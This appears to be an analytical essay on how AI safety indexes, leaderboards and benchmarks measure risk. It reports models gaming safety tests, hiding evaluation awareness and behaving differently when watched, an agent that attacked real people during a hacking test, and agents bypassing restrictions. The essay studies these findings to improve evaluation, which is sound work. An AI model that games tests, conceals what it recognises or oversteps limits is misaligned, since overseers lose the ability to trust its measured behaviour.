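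The reviewers' comments suggest that real incidents decided xAI's grade, above all reports that people had used Grok to generate sexual images of children on a large scale. The reviewers also mentioned lawsuits that link Google to deaths and self-harm among chatbot users, but apparently judged these less damaging. They may well be right. Under strictly equal weights, the benchmarks would have counted for four-ninths of the domain, and xAI would probably have got a better grade for a year in which its product did serious harm. This is a good argument for letting experts use discretion.

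Discretion also lets reviewers apply a standard to one company and not to another. Military use was a new indicator this year, and the sheets cover it for all nine companies. xAI has committed to deploying military AI "without ideological constraints", and Mistral builds defence applications while disclaiming responsibility for how customers deploy them. Yet the institute reports that reviewers explicitly weighed the indicator only for Anthropic. They criticised it for "questionable military engagements", although it has refused to support domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The grading scale is supposed to be absolute, but the reviewers may have expected more of Anthropic.

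Missing evidence causes a similar problem under Governance and Accountability. Reviewers noted that Alibaba had retaliated against an employee who reported a sexual assault, and gave the company a D-. Z.ai had no reported cases of retaliation and got an F. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at Z.ai, while others pointed out that it had no bad record. An F for a company with no published policy fits the written scale, but a reader could easily conclude that Z.ai treats whistleblowers worse than Alibaba does.

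The sheets also contain errors. Google DeepMind's AIR-Bench average is listed as 0.77, which cannot be right because the four category scores printed below it range from 0.81 to 0.85. Its HELM Safety average appears to leave out a score of zero on a test of social bias; with the zero, the average would be 0.70 instead of 0.87. The zero probably comes from a failed test run, but the sheet includes no explanation. Indicators for the same company can also cover different models. The benchmark results for xAI are for Grok 4.3, while the evidence on dangerous capabilities comes from the November 2025 card for Grok 4.1, even though xAI had published a newer card, for Grok 4.20, in April.

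None of these errors could explain a gap as large as that between a C and an F. They matter more in close cases, and outsiders can't tell which cases were close. The institute acknowledges a tension between expert discretion and consistency. It could keep the discretion and still publish reviewers' individual grades without names, so readers could see where the reviewers agreed and where one harsh or generous grade moved the average.

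### Contested choices about companies and commitments

The institute selects companies partly by how capable their models are. On April 11, 2026, it consulted Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes on their answers. It also considered whether companies were still investing in frontier systems, and it requires at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition because the company was still working towards superintelligence.

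The institute wants to cover the companies with the most capable models, which makes sense if those models pose the greatest dangers. But this choice limits what the index can show. AI21 Labs, which came third in the 2025 transparency index, does not appear. A company that stopped building frontier systems for safety reasons would no longer meet the selection criteria, so the index could not reward it for long. The regional rule also affects one of the headline findings, that inadequate safety is a global problem because the three failing companies come from the United States, China and Europe. Mistral is the only European company in the index, so the index provides little evidence about Europe as a whole.

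Five of the ten Information Sharing indicators record whether a company has signed or submitted something. These five cover a G7 reporting scheme, the European Union's code of practice, the safety commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, the institute's own survey and a 2025 statement on superintelligence. If the domains are weighted equally, and so are the indicators within each domain, these five make up 1/12 of the total score, which equals half the weight of the Existential Safety domain.

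Giving companies some credit for answering the survey helps to offset the disadvantage of being frank. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's announcement of the previous edition, calls participation "a win for transparency" that gives the public critical new information. The Summer 2026 survey supports this defence. OpenAI, for instance, answered that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, an admission it could have avoided by staying silent. Counting participation still looks self-serving, and it rewards companies twice, since their answers also supply evidence for other indicators.

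The superintelligence statement is harder to defend as an indicator. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI vastly more capable than humans, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the Future of Life Institute organised the statement. The institute includes it on the grounds that endorsement publicly commits companies and individuals to restraint. But people who take safety seriously disagree about whether a ban is wise, and by grading companies on support for its own campaign, the institute is partly measuring agreement with itself. The evidence is also weak. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the sheet records a handful of employee signatures, none from the companies' leaders. Zhang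 Peng, the head of Z.ai, is the only chief executive on the list.

Under even weights, one Information Sharing indicator counts for 1/60 of a company's overall score, so moving from an F to an A on it would add 4/60, or about 0.07. That is more than the 0.01 by which Z.ai finished ahead of Alibaba. Z.ai had answered the survey and its chief executive had signed the statement, while Alibaba had done neither. Fifth place may therefore have depended on those two indicators, which both concern the institute's own projects, although only the reviewers could confirm it.

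Chinese companies face a further disadvantage, because several of the schemes come from Western governments. The sheet lists DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba as having made no submission to the G7 scheme, with a note that they are not based in a G7 country. The institute tries to compensate by giving reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation, which explains that companies there may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because the state sets different expectations. This is sensible, but each reviewer still has to decide how much allowance to make.

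Some of the published criticism of the method comes from the panel itself. One reviewer wrote that the Current Harms domain is "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and another found that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly. In the trade press, eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* says that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs, and that the index is more useful for comparing how companies govern themselves than for choosing a product. That seems fair, because most of the indicators concern policies, disclosures and procedures.

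### How country scorecards compare

The makers of country scorecards face the same choices, and also the problem that a government can pass a law without anything changing. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026), the methodology document for the index of the same name, arranges the index's 38 indicators in a grid. The rows are five subjects: inclusion, ethics and sustainability, labour and skills, trust and safety, and the use of AI in public services. The columns are government action, civil society action and conditions in the country.

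Seventeen indicators cover government policy on topics such as children's rights, AI literacy and public procurement. Only one of the 17 is "Safety and security", so a country's overall score is a weak measure of AI safety in the narrow sense. Five indicators cover civil society, and 15 cover background conditions, including the cost of devices, the rule of law and the share of energy from low-carbon sources. The last indicator is the penalty for unacceptable-risk systems.

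For each policy topic, researchers look for a law, strategy or similar framework. They record whether it is binding, names a body to carry it out, has a plan and a budget, and provides for monitoring. The results therefore differ from a simple count of documents. About 126 of the 135 governments have made some commitment on responsible AI, but the average score is only about 35 out of 100. Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in 55% of the cases where a framework was active, and in 45% of such cases in the Global South.

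Even so, implementation in this sense means that a country has set up ways to put a framework into practice, which may not work. A country could have a binding law on AI in the workplace, a funded regulator and a monitoring plan while employers carried on as before. Researchers would need to measure what happens to workers to find out, which is much harder to do in 135 countries. In a foreword to the report, Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, argues that an index that only counted frameworks would have encouraged the illusion of progress. He is right that this one does better, but indicators about plans and budgets don't support his claim that it shows "whether frameworks reach people".

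The penalty comes closest to measuring what governments do with AI, because it depends on credible evidence that they have deployed a harmful system. But journalists and campaigners are more likely to expose such a system in a country where they can work freely, so a secretive government may escape a penalty that a more open one receives.

Background conditions also count toward the score, so a rich, peaceful country with cheap phones and strong courts earns points before it has done anything about AI. Adeleke and colleagues include these conditions because a policy is unlikely to protect anyone without them. This is reasonable, but it means a low score can reflect poverty as much as neglect. Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme makes a similar point in another foreword, writing that implementation gaps are often "development gaps".

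A single law can also change many countries' results at once. The EU's AI Act accounts for roughly two-thirds of the enforceable protections that the index has recorded since its first edition. Binding rules have increased largely because of this one EU decision, but a reader who saw only the totals might think dozens of governments had independently reached the same conclusion. The data run through the end of September 2025.

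Adeleke and colleagues include an annex that tests how their index's results change under different modelling choices and when individual indicators change. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index report has no equivalent, so it is less open in this respect.

Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool instead compares the strength of countries' AI sectors. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) describes an index that scores 36 countries on 42 indicators in eight groups, with weights set by the AI Index's panel of experts. The groups are responsible AI, policy and governance, research, the economy, education, diversity, public opinion and infrastructure. The indicators range from journal publications and private investment to the number of AI laws a country has passed, according to Campus Technology's *United States Leads in Stanford HAI Global AI Ranking* (2024). The 2024 edition also counted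 mentions of AI in legislatures.

Such counts measure political attention to AI but are a poor guide to safety. A law that subsidises data centres counts as much as one that requires safety testing, and a parliament that passes ten narrow laws scores higher than one that passes a single comprehensive law. A debate adds to the number of mentions even if every speaker opposes regulation. Because the tool adds everything together, a country can also offset a weak record on responsible AI with high private investment. That is fine for a measure of vibrancy, but it means a high rank is not a reliable sign of good governance.

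The tool lets users change the weights. In Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings*, Vanessa Parli, the institute's director of research, calls this feature unique among national AI indices. Someone who cares only about responsible AI can set the weights of the other groups to zero and see a different comparison. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) describes the next version, which keeps the adjustable features and uses fewer indicators. But few people who hear about a ranking will ever adjust it. The Campus Technology headline gave the result under the experts' default weights, which put the United States first.

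## Do safety leaderboards measure safety?

A leaderboard's makers give every model the same tests, so they don't need a panel of reviewers. This avoids the arguments about expert judgement that complicate company grades, but it makes the scores depend entirely on the tests. A model's score should change because the model is more or less safe, but it can also change because the model is more capable, the makers weight the tests differently, or the model detects that it is being tested.

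### How CAIS calculates its Risk Index

The Center for AI Safety's Risk Index combines six tests. The Center runs all six itself, so it doesn't have to rely on the results that developers choose to publish. The AI Index's safety table does rely on those results, and most of it is empty.

| Test | What the model does | What raises its risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (refusal set) | Receives biology questions with both beneficial and dangerous uses | Giving useful answers |
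| Agent Red Teaming | Faces attempts to get past its safeguards | Giving in to them |
| Humanity's Last Exam (miscalibration) | Answers very hard academic questions and states its confidence | Being more confident than its accuracy justifies |
| MASK | Answers questions under pressure to lie | Deliberately giving false answers |
| Machiavelli | Makes choices in text-based stories | Deceiving and exploiting others |
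| TextQuests Harm | Plays text-based adventure games | Taking intentionally harmful actions |

The index is a plain average of six test scores, where lower is safer, so a model that lowers its score on one test by 30 points lowers its overall score by 5 points if its other scores stay the same.

Claude Opus 4.5's leading score of 33.6 at launch could have come from six results close to 34, or from two complete failures and four almost perfect results.

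Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, so the launch ranking is of little use to anyone choosing a model today. Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes more recent results on its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* site, which reports each of its 17 benchmarks separately. In November 2026, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 5.7% chance of breaking the safeguards of Google's Gemini 4 Neon, compared with 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data.

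Some of the CAIS tests can also be interpreted in more than one way. A model can do well on the biology test because it refuses to answer or because it doesn't know the answers. Two of the six tests take place in games, so a third of the risk score depends on how a model behaves in fiction. Games let researchers watch a model make many connected decisions without anyone being hurt, but a model that betrays a character in a story may not betray a real user.

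### How weights change the ranking

Suppose an index has only two tests, one on biology and one on deception, and lower scores are safer. Model A scores 10 on biology and 50 on deception. Model B scores 35 and 30.

| Weighting | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | (10 + 50) / 2 = 30 | (35 + 30) / 2 = 32.5 | A |
| Deception counts double | (10 + 2 × 50) / 3 = 36.7 | (35 + 2 × 30) / 3 = 31.7 | B |

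The ranking has changed even though the models are the same. Model B moves ahead once deception has more than 1.25 times the weight of biology, and experts could easily disagree about the relative weights by more than that.

Tests can have unequal influence on a ranking even when their official weights are equal. If every model scores between 48 and 52 on one test and between 10 and 90 on another, the second test will largely determine the ranking. Readers would need to see the results of each test to notice this.

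One alternative is to measure safety in a unit that means something outside the test, such as money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, ranks models by how much it costs to break their safeguards. The cost differed more than a hundredfold among four leading models. A price is more useful than a score of 33.6 to a company deciding how to protect itself, although it reflects only the risk of deliberate misuse.

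### Why other safety indexes give different answers

Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, starts from a different idea of risk. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring platform tracks models from 15 developers in four domains: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Models get a capability score for what they could do and a safety score for things like refusing harmful requests, resisting jailbreaks and being honest. The Risk Index combines them, so higher capability raises a model's risk and better safeguards lower it. A simple rule that works this way is:

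Risk = capability × (1 − safety / 100)

Under this illustrative rule, a model with a capability of 40 and a safety score of 80 has a risk of 8. If its successor has a capability of 80 and the same safety score, its risk is 16, even though it refuses harmful requests just as reliably. The CAIS index mostly measures how a model behaves, so the two models might score the same on it. Concordia's approach makes more sense for misuse, where a safeguard failure does more damage if the model is more capable.

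Concordia's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, found large increases over the previous year:

- cyberattacks: 31%
- biological risks: 38%
- chemical risks: 17%
- loss of control: 50%

These figures are for the cumulative maximum, the highest risk score that any model has reached so far. It can't fall, and it could rise if one developer released a high-risk model even while 14 others made theirs safer. In the same report, the GPT and Claude families had low and stable scores, while the scores of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose and then fell in every domain except loss of control. The maximum is worth tracking because an attacker will look for the most useful model with the weakest safeguards, but it doesn't measure the risk of the typical model. A 50% rise in the index also doesn't mean that a disaster is 50% more likely.

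Much of the increase probably came from models becoming more capable. In a year, the best score rose from 25 to 40 on the Cybench hacking challenges and from 55.4 to 91.7 on a test of exploiting software flaws. Concordia also found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, were far more capable than other models but about equally safe.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another index on December 1. The index uses four public evaluations and one of the company's own, which tests whether models still refuse when users try common tricks. The score combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones on the same subjects, and gives more weight to refusals. Artificial Analysis included the harmless requests because a model that refused everything would otherwise come first. By contrast, a model that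 refused everything would get a perfect score on the CAIS biology test.

Artificial Analysis deliberately began its new index with harms that almost everyone condemns, and left subjects such as deception and manipulation for later versions. Three of the six CAIS tests concern overconfidence, lying or strategic deception. A model that never helps with weapons but often lies could therefore do well on the Artificial Analysis index and badly on the CAIS one.

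The two indexes may be testing different things. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, without separate safety filters. This is realistic, since an attacker can remove the filters from a downloaded model. But it means the ranking combines commercial models tested with whatever protection their companies have added and open-weight models tested without it.

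Such differences affect rankings. In *A Safety Report*, researchers at Fudan University and three other institutions averaged results on standard safety benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro came second with a "safe rate" of 88.06%, behind GPT-5.2 with 91.59%. Gemini 3 Pro had come ninth on the CAIS index. The two lists include different models, so the positions aren't strictly comparable, but a buyer who saw only one list could conclude that Gemini is among the safer models or among the less safe ones, depending on the list.

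### Do safety benchmarks just measure capability?

If smarter models automatically score better on a safety benchmark, a company can present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) checked how often this was possible. Nine of its 12 authors worked at CAIS, which launched its dashboard in 2025.

Their main analysis covered 26 chat models and had three steps:

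1. They collected the models' results on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU, which tests general knowledge, and GSM8K, which consists of school maths problems. They rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that none counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.
2. They found the first principal component of these results, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks that captures the most variation among the models. Each model's value on this combination is its capability score. The component accounted for 70.8% of the variation. Scores ran from at least 4.85, for Mixtral 8x22B, down to −7.56 for a very small Qwen model.
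3. They ranked the models by capability score and again by each safety benchmark, then calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

When there are no ties, the Spearman correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The two orders are nearly the same. Four models' ranks differ by one place, so Σd² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%.

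Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 40% low. For comparison, they note that maths scores on the SAT and ACT, the two main American college admission tests, correlate at 81.5%. The capability benchmarks in the study correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
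| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in a conversation | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two anonymous models | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Unequal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| RMS calibration error | Match between confidence and accuracy | 20.1% (with accuracy) |
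| Three sets of jailbreaks | Resistance to attacks on safeguards | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful behaviour in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology part | Lack of knowledge that could help make weapons | −87.5% |

A higher score means a safer model on every benchmark, so a negative correlation means that more capable models scored worse. Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study were strongly correlated with general capability. Results were similar for the amount of computing power used in training, which had correlations of 79.8% with MT-Bench and 61.5% with Chatbot Arena.

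Two tests with similar names can measure very different things. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while RMS calibration error had 20.1%. They differ because the Brier score adds a second term to the calibration error, which is p(1 − p) for a group of answers that are right with probability p. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is a model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. RMS calibration error is zero for both. But the Brier score's extra term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first model and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second, which makes the first look much better calibrated.

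The Brier score is still useful for comparing two calibration methods on one model, but Ren and colleagues doubt that people will use such measures only for limited purposes like this. They give the example of BBQ, a test of social bias with one set of ambiguous questions and another that supplies the missing information. Results on the second set have a 76.8% correlation with capability. BBQ's creators intended that set only as a comparison, but Google DeepMind reported its score there as a safety result.

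### What a high correlation proves

A benchmark can correlate highly with capability and still measure safety. A model that knows more medicine will probably give fewer dangerous answers about drug doses, which makes its users safer even if the developer did no safety work. Ren and colleagues accept this. They advise researchers to spend less time on problems that bigger models will solve anyway and more on those that will remain.

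A high correlation between safety scores and general capability undermines a company's claim to have made special progress on safety. If models usually score higher on TruthfulQA as they become more capable, a higher score is weak evidence that anyone worked on honesty. The company could make a better case by comparing the model with others of similar capability, or with the same model before safety training.

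The correlation also doesn't show that capability caused the higher safety scores. Companies that can afford the most computing power can also afford the most safety training, so comparing companies can't easily separate the effect of capability from the effect of that training.

A low correlation with capability also doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since a coin toss has no correlation with capability. The study's cut-off only makes sense for spotting safetywashing. Capability predicts results on the WMDP biology test (−87.5%) about as well as on QuALITY (88.8%), but the WMDP correlation is negative, so nobody can get a better WMDP score just by building a smarter model.

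The 40% line is also imprecise. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 70%. This range comes from a standard calculation that treats the models as independent, even though several belong to the same families. Chatbot Arena's 62.1% is therefore weaker evidence than MT-Bench's 78.7%, and the broad pattern in the table is more reliable than the position of any benchmark near the line.

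### Did CAIS apply the lesson to its dashboard?

Safety leaderboards mostly do measure safety. None of the six tests in the Risk Index is among those the study found to be closely and positively correlated with capability. The study included Machiavelli and also covered jailbreaks, calibration error and hazardous biology knowledge. All of these had low or negative correlations with capability, so a developer would not expect to climb the risk leaderboard just by training a larger model. The launch results fit this, since Gemini 3 Pro led on capability but came ninth on risk. High capability didn't rule out a good result, since Claude Opus 4.5 averaged second place on both capability leaderboards and came first on risk.

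The overconfidence test is a possible exception. The 2024 figure of 20.1% came from MMLU, whose questions are much easier than those of Humanity's Last Exam. On very hard questions, a model that is always 90% confident but right only 10% of the time has a calibration error of 80 points. If a new version is just as confident but right half the time, the error falls to 40 points. The new version is no better at judging what it knows, yet its risk score improves by almost 7 points (40 / 6). Capability could affect this part of the index far more than the old correlation suggests.

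Machiavelli has a sixth of the weight in the CAIS index, but Ren and colleagues found few large differences among models on it. If that is still true, it has much less than a sixth of the influence on the ranking.

The study recommended that new safety evaluations report their correlation with capability, but CAIS didn't report it when it announced the dashboard. CAIS could easily do so, because it tests the same models for both capability and risk. Artificial Analysis comes closer by publishing charts that plot its safety scores and refusal rates against its intelligence scores.

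The 2024 correlations come from models such as Llama-3 and Mixtral, and there appears to be no full replication on models from 2025 or 2026. Concordia found that reasoning models are more capable but about equally safe, and the cost of breaking four leading models varies a hundredfold. Both results suggest that refusal and honesty tests are still fairly separate from capability. Researchers still need to repeat the study, especially since developers have changed their safety training and some correlations may have changed with it.

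### Models that recognise tests

A test can be independent of capability and still be a poor guide to how a model will behave in use. Models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening.

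cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, separates two properties. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise a test. Evaluation invariance is the degree to which it behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is in one. A model can be fully aware and still get an accurate score, as long as the awareness doesn't change what it does.

Models commonly recognize when they are being evaluated, and they often don't mention it. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. Anyone who read only what the models wrote would have concluded that awareness was falling, when it had risen.

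In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. If Chinese models' safety scores now improve on an index that tracks them over time, such as Concordia's, some of the improvement could come from models recognising the tests.

The effect of test awareness on behaviour is harder to measure. Anthropic's own audit found that awareness of a test was linked to Claude Mythos 5.2's behaviour in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

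A small experiment suggests how much a model's behaviour can change when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting opportunity to cheat. Adding one sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative because the work took a couple of days and this comparison used a single task.

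If such an effect is widespread, it could reverse a ranking. Suppose a model cheats 7% of the time when it recognises a test and 34% of the time when it doesn't, and that it recognises 80% of tests. Its measured cheating rate will be:

0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 34% = 12.4%

A model that cheats less than 20% of the time when it detects signs of a test, and more than 20% of the time otherwise, will look better on the leaderboard than one that cheats 20% of the time in every situation. It will still cheat more in ordinary use, where neither model detects signs of a test.

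Safety evaluations can make a model look less safe than it is in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. In each long task, the agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the evaluations.

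Hsu and Arnesen think the explanation may be the purpose a model infers for a test. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success rate, but telling it the test's correct purpose raised the rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it. A model that infers that a test measures persistence might bypass a restriction it would follow in normal work. A leaderboard therefore can't correct for test awareness by making every score slightly worse, because the error can go in either direction and probably differs between models.

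Bad results may still deserve more trust than good ones. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, without a valid basis, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That is a reason to take harmful choices in Machiavelli and TextQuests seriously, but it gives no extra reason to trust a model that behaves well in them.

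A good result on a safety leaderboard still needs checking. When the Center for AI Safety named Claude Opus 4.5 the safest frontier model, it also noted that Anthropic's internal audit had found a tendency towards evaluation awareness and dishonesty. The risk score is not adjusted for these findings.

The most direct check is to compare test results with behaviour in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats fixed tests as a way to measure known risks, and combines them with monitoring during training and use. The makers of public leaderboards generally lack the records OpenAI has of how people use its models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) sets out a plan for outside researchers to spend six weeks at the company, examining how well its internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating.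 To check a public ranking this way, researchers would need access to every company on it.

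## Which risks go uncounted, and why?

A model can pass a safety test without recognising it as a test and still be dangerous in ways the test doesn't cover. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, points out that a benchmark tests only for harms its developers chose in advance. Running it faster or more cheaply cannot reveal any others. Gaikwad found that non-English prompts led one current open-weight model to produce harms that English benchmarks miss. Drug trials have the same limit, since doctors can learn little from a sound result about patients the researchers left out.

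Summary reports have these same gaps because their numbers come from existing tests. Three groups of researchers have tried to find out how large the gaps are.

### What the benchmarks cover

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks from AI conference papers and preprints. It defines safety broadly, including fairness and privacy, and sorts the benchmarks by whether people are aware of the risk each one covers and whether they understand that risk.

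| Kind of risk | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known and understood | Toxic language, or jailbreaks from a fixed list | 170 |
| Known but poorly understood | New jailbreaks that an automated search discovers | 33 |
| Understood elsewhere but overlooked in safety testing | Failure on data unlike the training data | 5 |
| Wholly unforeseen | Harmful behaviour that emerges when several models interact | 2 |

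Yu and colleagues call their counts indicative. They stopped adding benchmarks once new batches showed no new patterns, so the 210 are neither a complete list nor a random sample. This matters little because the split between 170 and 2 is so lopsided. The split is also expected, since a benchmark needs a scoring rule and it is hard to write one for a failure nobody has imagined. A more avoidable problem is that the risks covered are stated explicitly for only 72 of the 210 benchmarks.

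*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared benchmarks with the needs of European regulators. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies for developers to evaluate. The team used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label which of these each of 194,955 questions from six benchmarks tests. To check the model, experts labelled 597 of the questions. Agreement was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

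The model assigned 104,640 questions to hallucination and 56,249 to discriminatory bias. It assigned 17 to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and five to autonomy. It found none on evading human oversight, on self-replication or self-improvement, or on automated AI research.

The zeros are less alarming than they look because almost 60% of the questions come from MMLU, a general knowledge test not designed to detect self-replication. The six benchmarks also exclude specialised tests such as WMDP and Cybench, which are on the AI Index's list.

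Some of the large numbers are also doubtful. MMLU supplies more than 80% of the hallucination questions because the model that classified the questions counted ordinary factual ones that an AI might get wrong. It also classed 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, which is hard to believe because the exam consists of academic questions. Only 30 of the 597 questions that experts checked came from that exam.

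Prandi and colleagues reply that they wanted to examine the evidence companies offer publicly, and five of the six benchmarks come from large developers' documents. Their study is good evidence that the most familiar benchmarks cannot show compliance with the EU's code, but weak evidence about safety testing as a whole.

Newer benchmarks fill some of the gaps. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks from April 2023 to March 2026 for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. The table shows how many benchmarks explicitly target each risk, and some target more than one.

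| Risk | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Several agents colluding, leaking information or misleading one another | 9 |
| Corruption of an agent's memory | 7 |
| Loss of human control, including self-replication and resistance to shutdown | 6 |
| Exposure of private data | 6 |
| Malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads | 5 |
| Mistakes in using tools | 5 |
| Harmful tasks at a user's request | 4 |
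| Pursuit of a goal in ways that break rules or ethical limits | 4 |
| Damage to the physical world or to other systems | 3 |
| Unreliable behaviour, such as acting on invented information | 0 |

The six benchmarks on human control all date from 2025 or 2026. One of them, RepliBench, has 86 tasks on self-replication, a subject on which Prandi and colleagues found no questions. Automated AI research is not among the ten categories.

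A large number of benchmarks can still cover a narrow range of risks. All nine multi-agent benchmarks run in isolated test environments with a limited set of tools, and none tests how one agent's error spreads through a group. The memory benchmarks focus on attackers who tamper with an agent's memory. None tests whether an agent that runs out of room and summarises its own history drops the instruction to ask before acting, an ordinary failure that needs no attacker. Li and colleagues cite real incidents in which agents did this and then took destructive actions.

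Nobody can safely fill such gaps by assuming that a model that does well on one risk will do well on another. Li and colleagues tested 12 models on four benchmarks covering misuse, hidden instructions and rule-breaking. Agreement among the four rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). Four benchmarks are too few to prove that the risks are unrelated, but the result gives no support for treating one score as a guide to the rest.

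### Testing outside public benchmarks

Besides using public benchmarks, companies run their own tests for dangerous capabilities and bring in outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, often confidentially. A Future of Life Institute reviewer credited Anthropic with strong evaluations of autonomous AI research and scheming, so at least one company tests for something that Prandi and colleagues found no questions about.

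The reviewers also found this testing incomplete. No company had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model in the index. Such a trial compares how well people carry out steps towards a harmful goal with and without the model's help. Meta had not tested for manipulation, and xAI had no data on automated AI research. Private testing makes the gap smaller than the public benchmarks suggest, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

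### Severity and frequency

Even a risk with a benchmark may have no measure of how severe or how common the harm is. In the review by Yu and colleagues, 166 of the 210 benchmarks (79%) score models mainly or entirely by the share of tests they pass or fail. An insult and usable instructions for a poison can then each count as one failure. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

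Frequency goes missing because the test-makers choose how many questions to ask on each subject, and real users ask in different proportions. Yu and colleagues suggest a correction:

Exposure per query = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of real queries that concern the subject. They take it from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and take refusal rates from a benchmark called AIR 2024. For Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, the results for two subjects are:

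| Subject | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Calculation | Harmful answers per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.022 × 0.0005 | 11 |
| Hate speech | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.049 × 0.0014 | 69 |

The refusal rates differ by less than three percentage points, but users would get a harmful answer about six times as often for hate speech, because the model fails 2.2 times as often on that subject and users raise it 2.8 times as often.

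The calculation assumes that the model fails on real requests as often as on test prompts, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample. It also leaves out severity, which readers have to judge separately. If a harmful answer about self-harm does more than about six times the damage of a hateful one, self-harm is the bigger problem despite being rarer.

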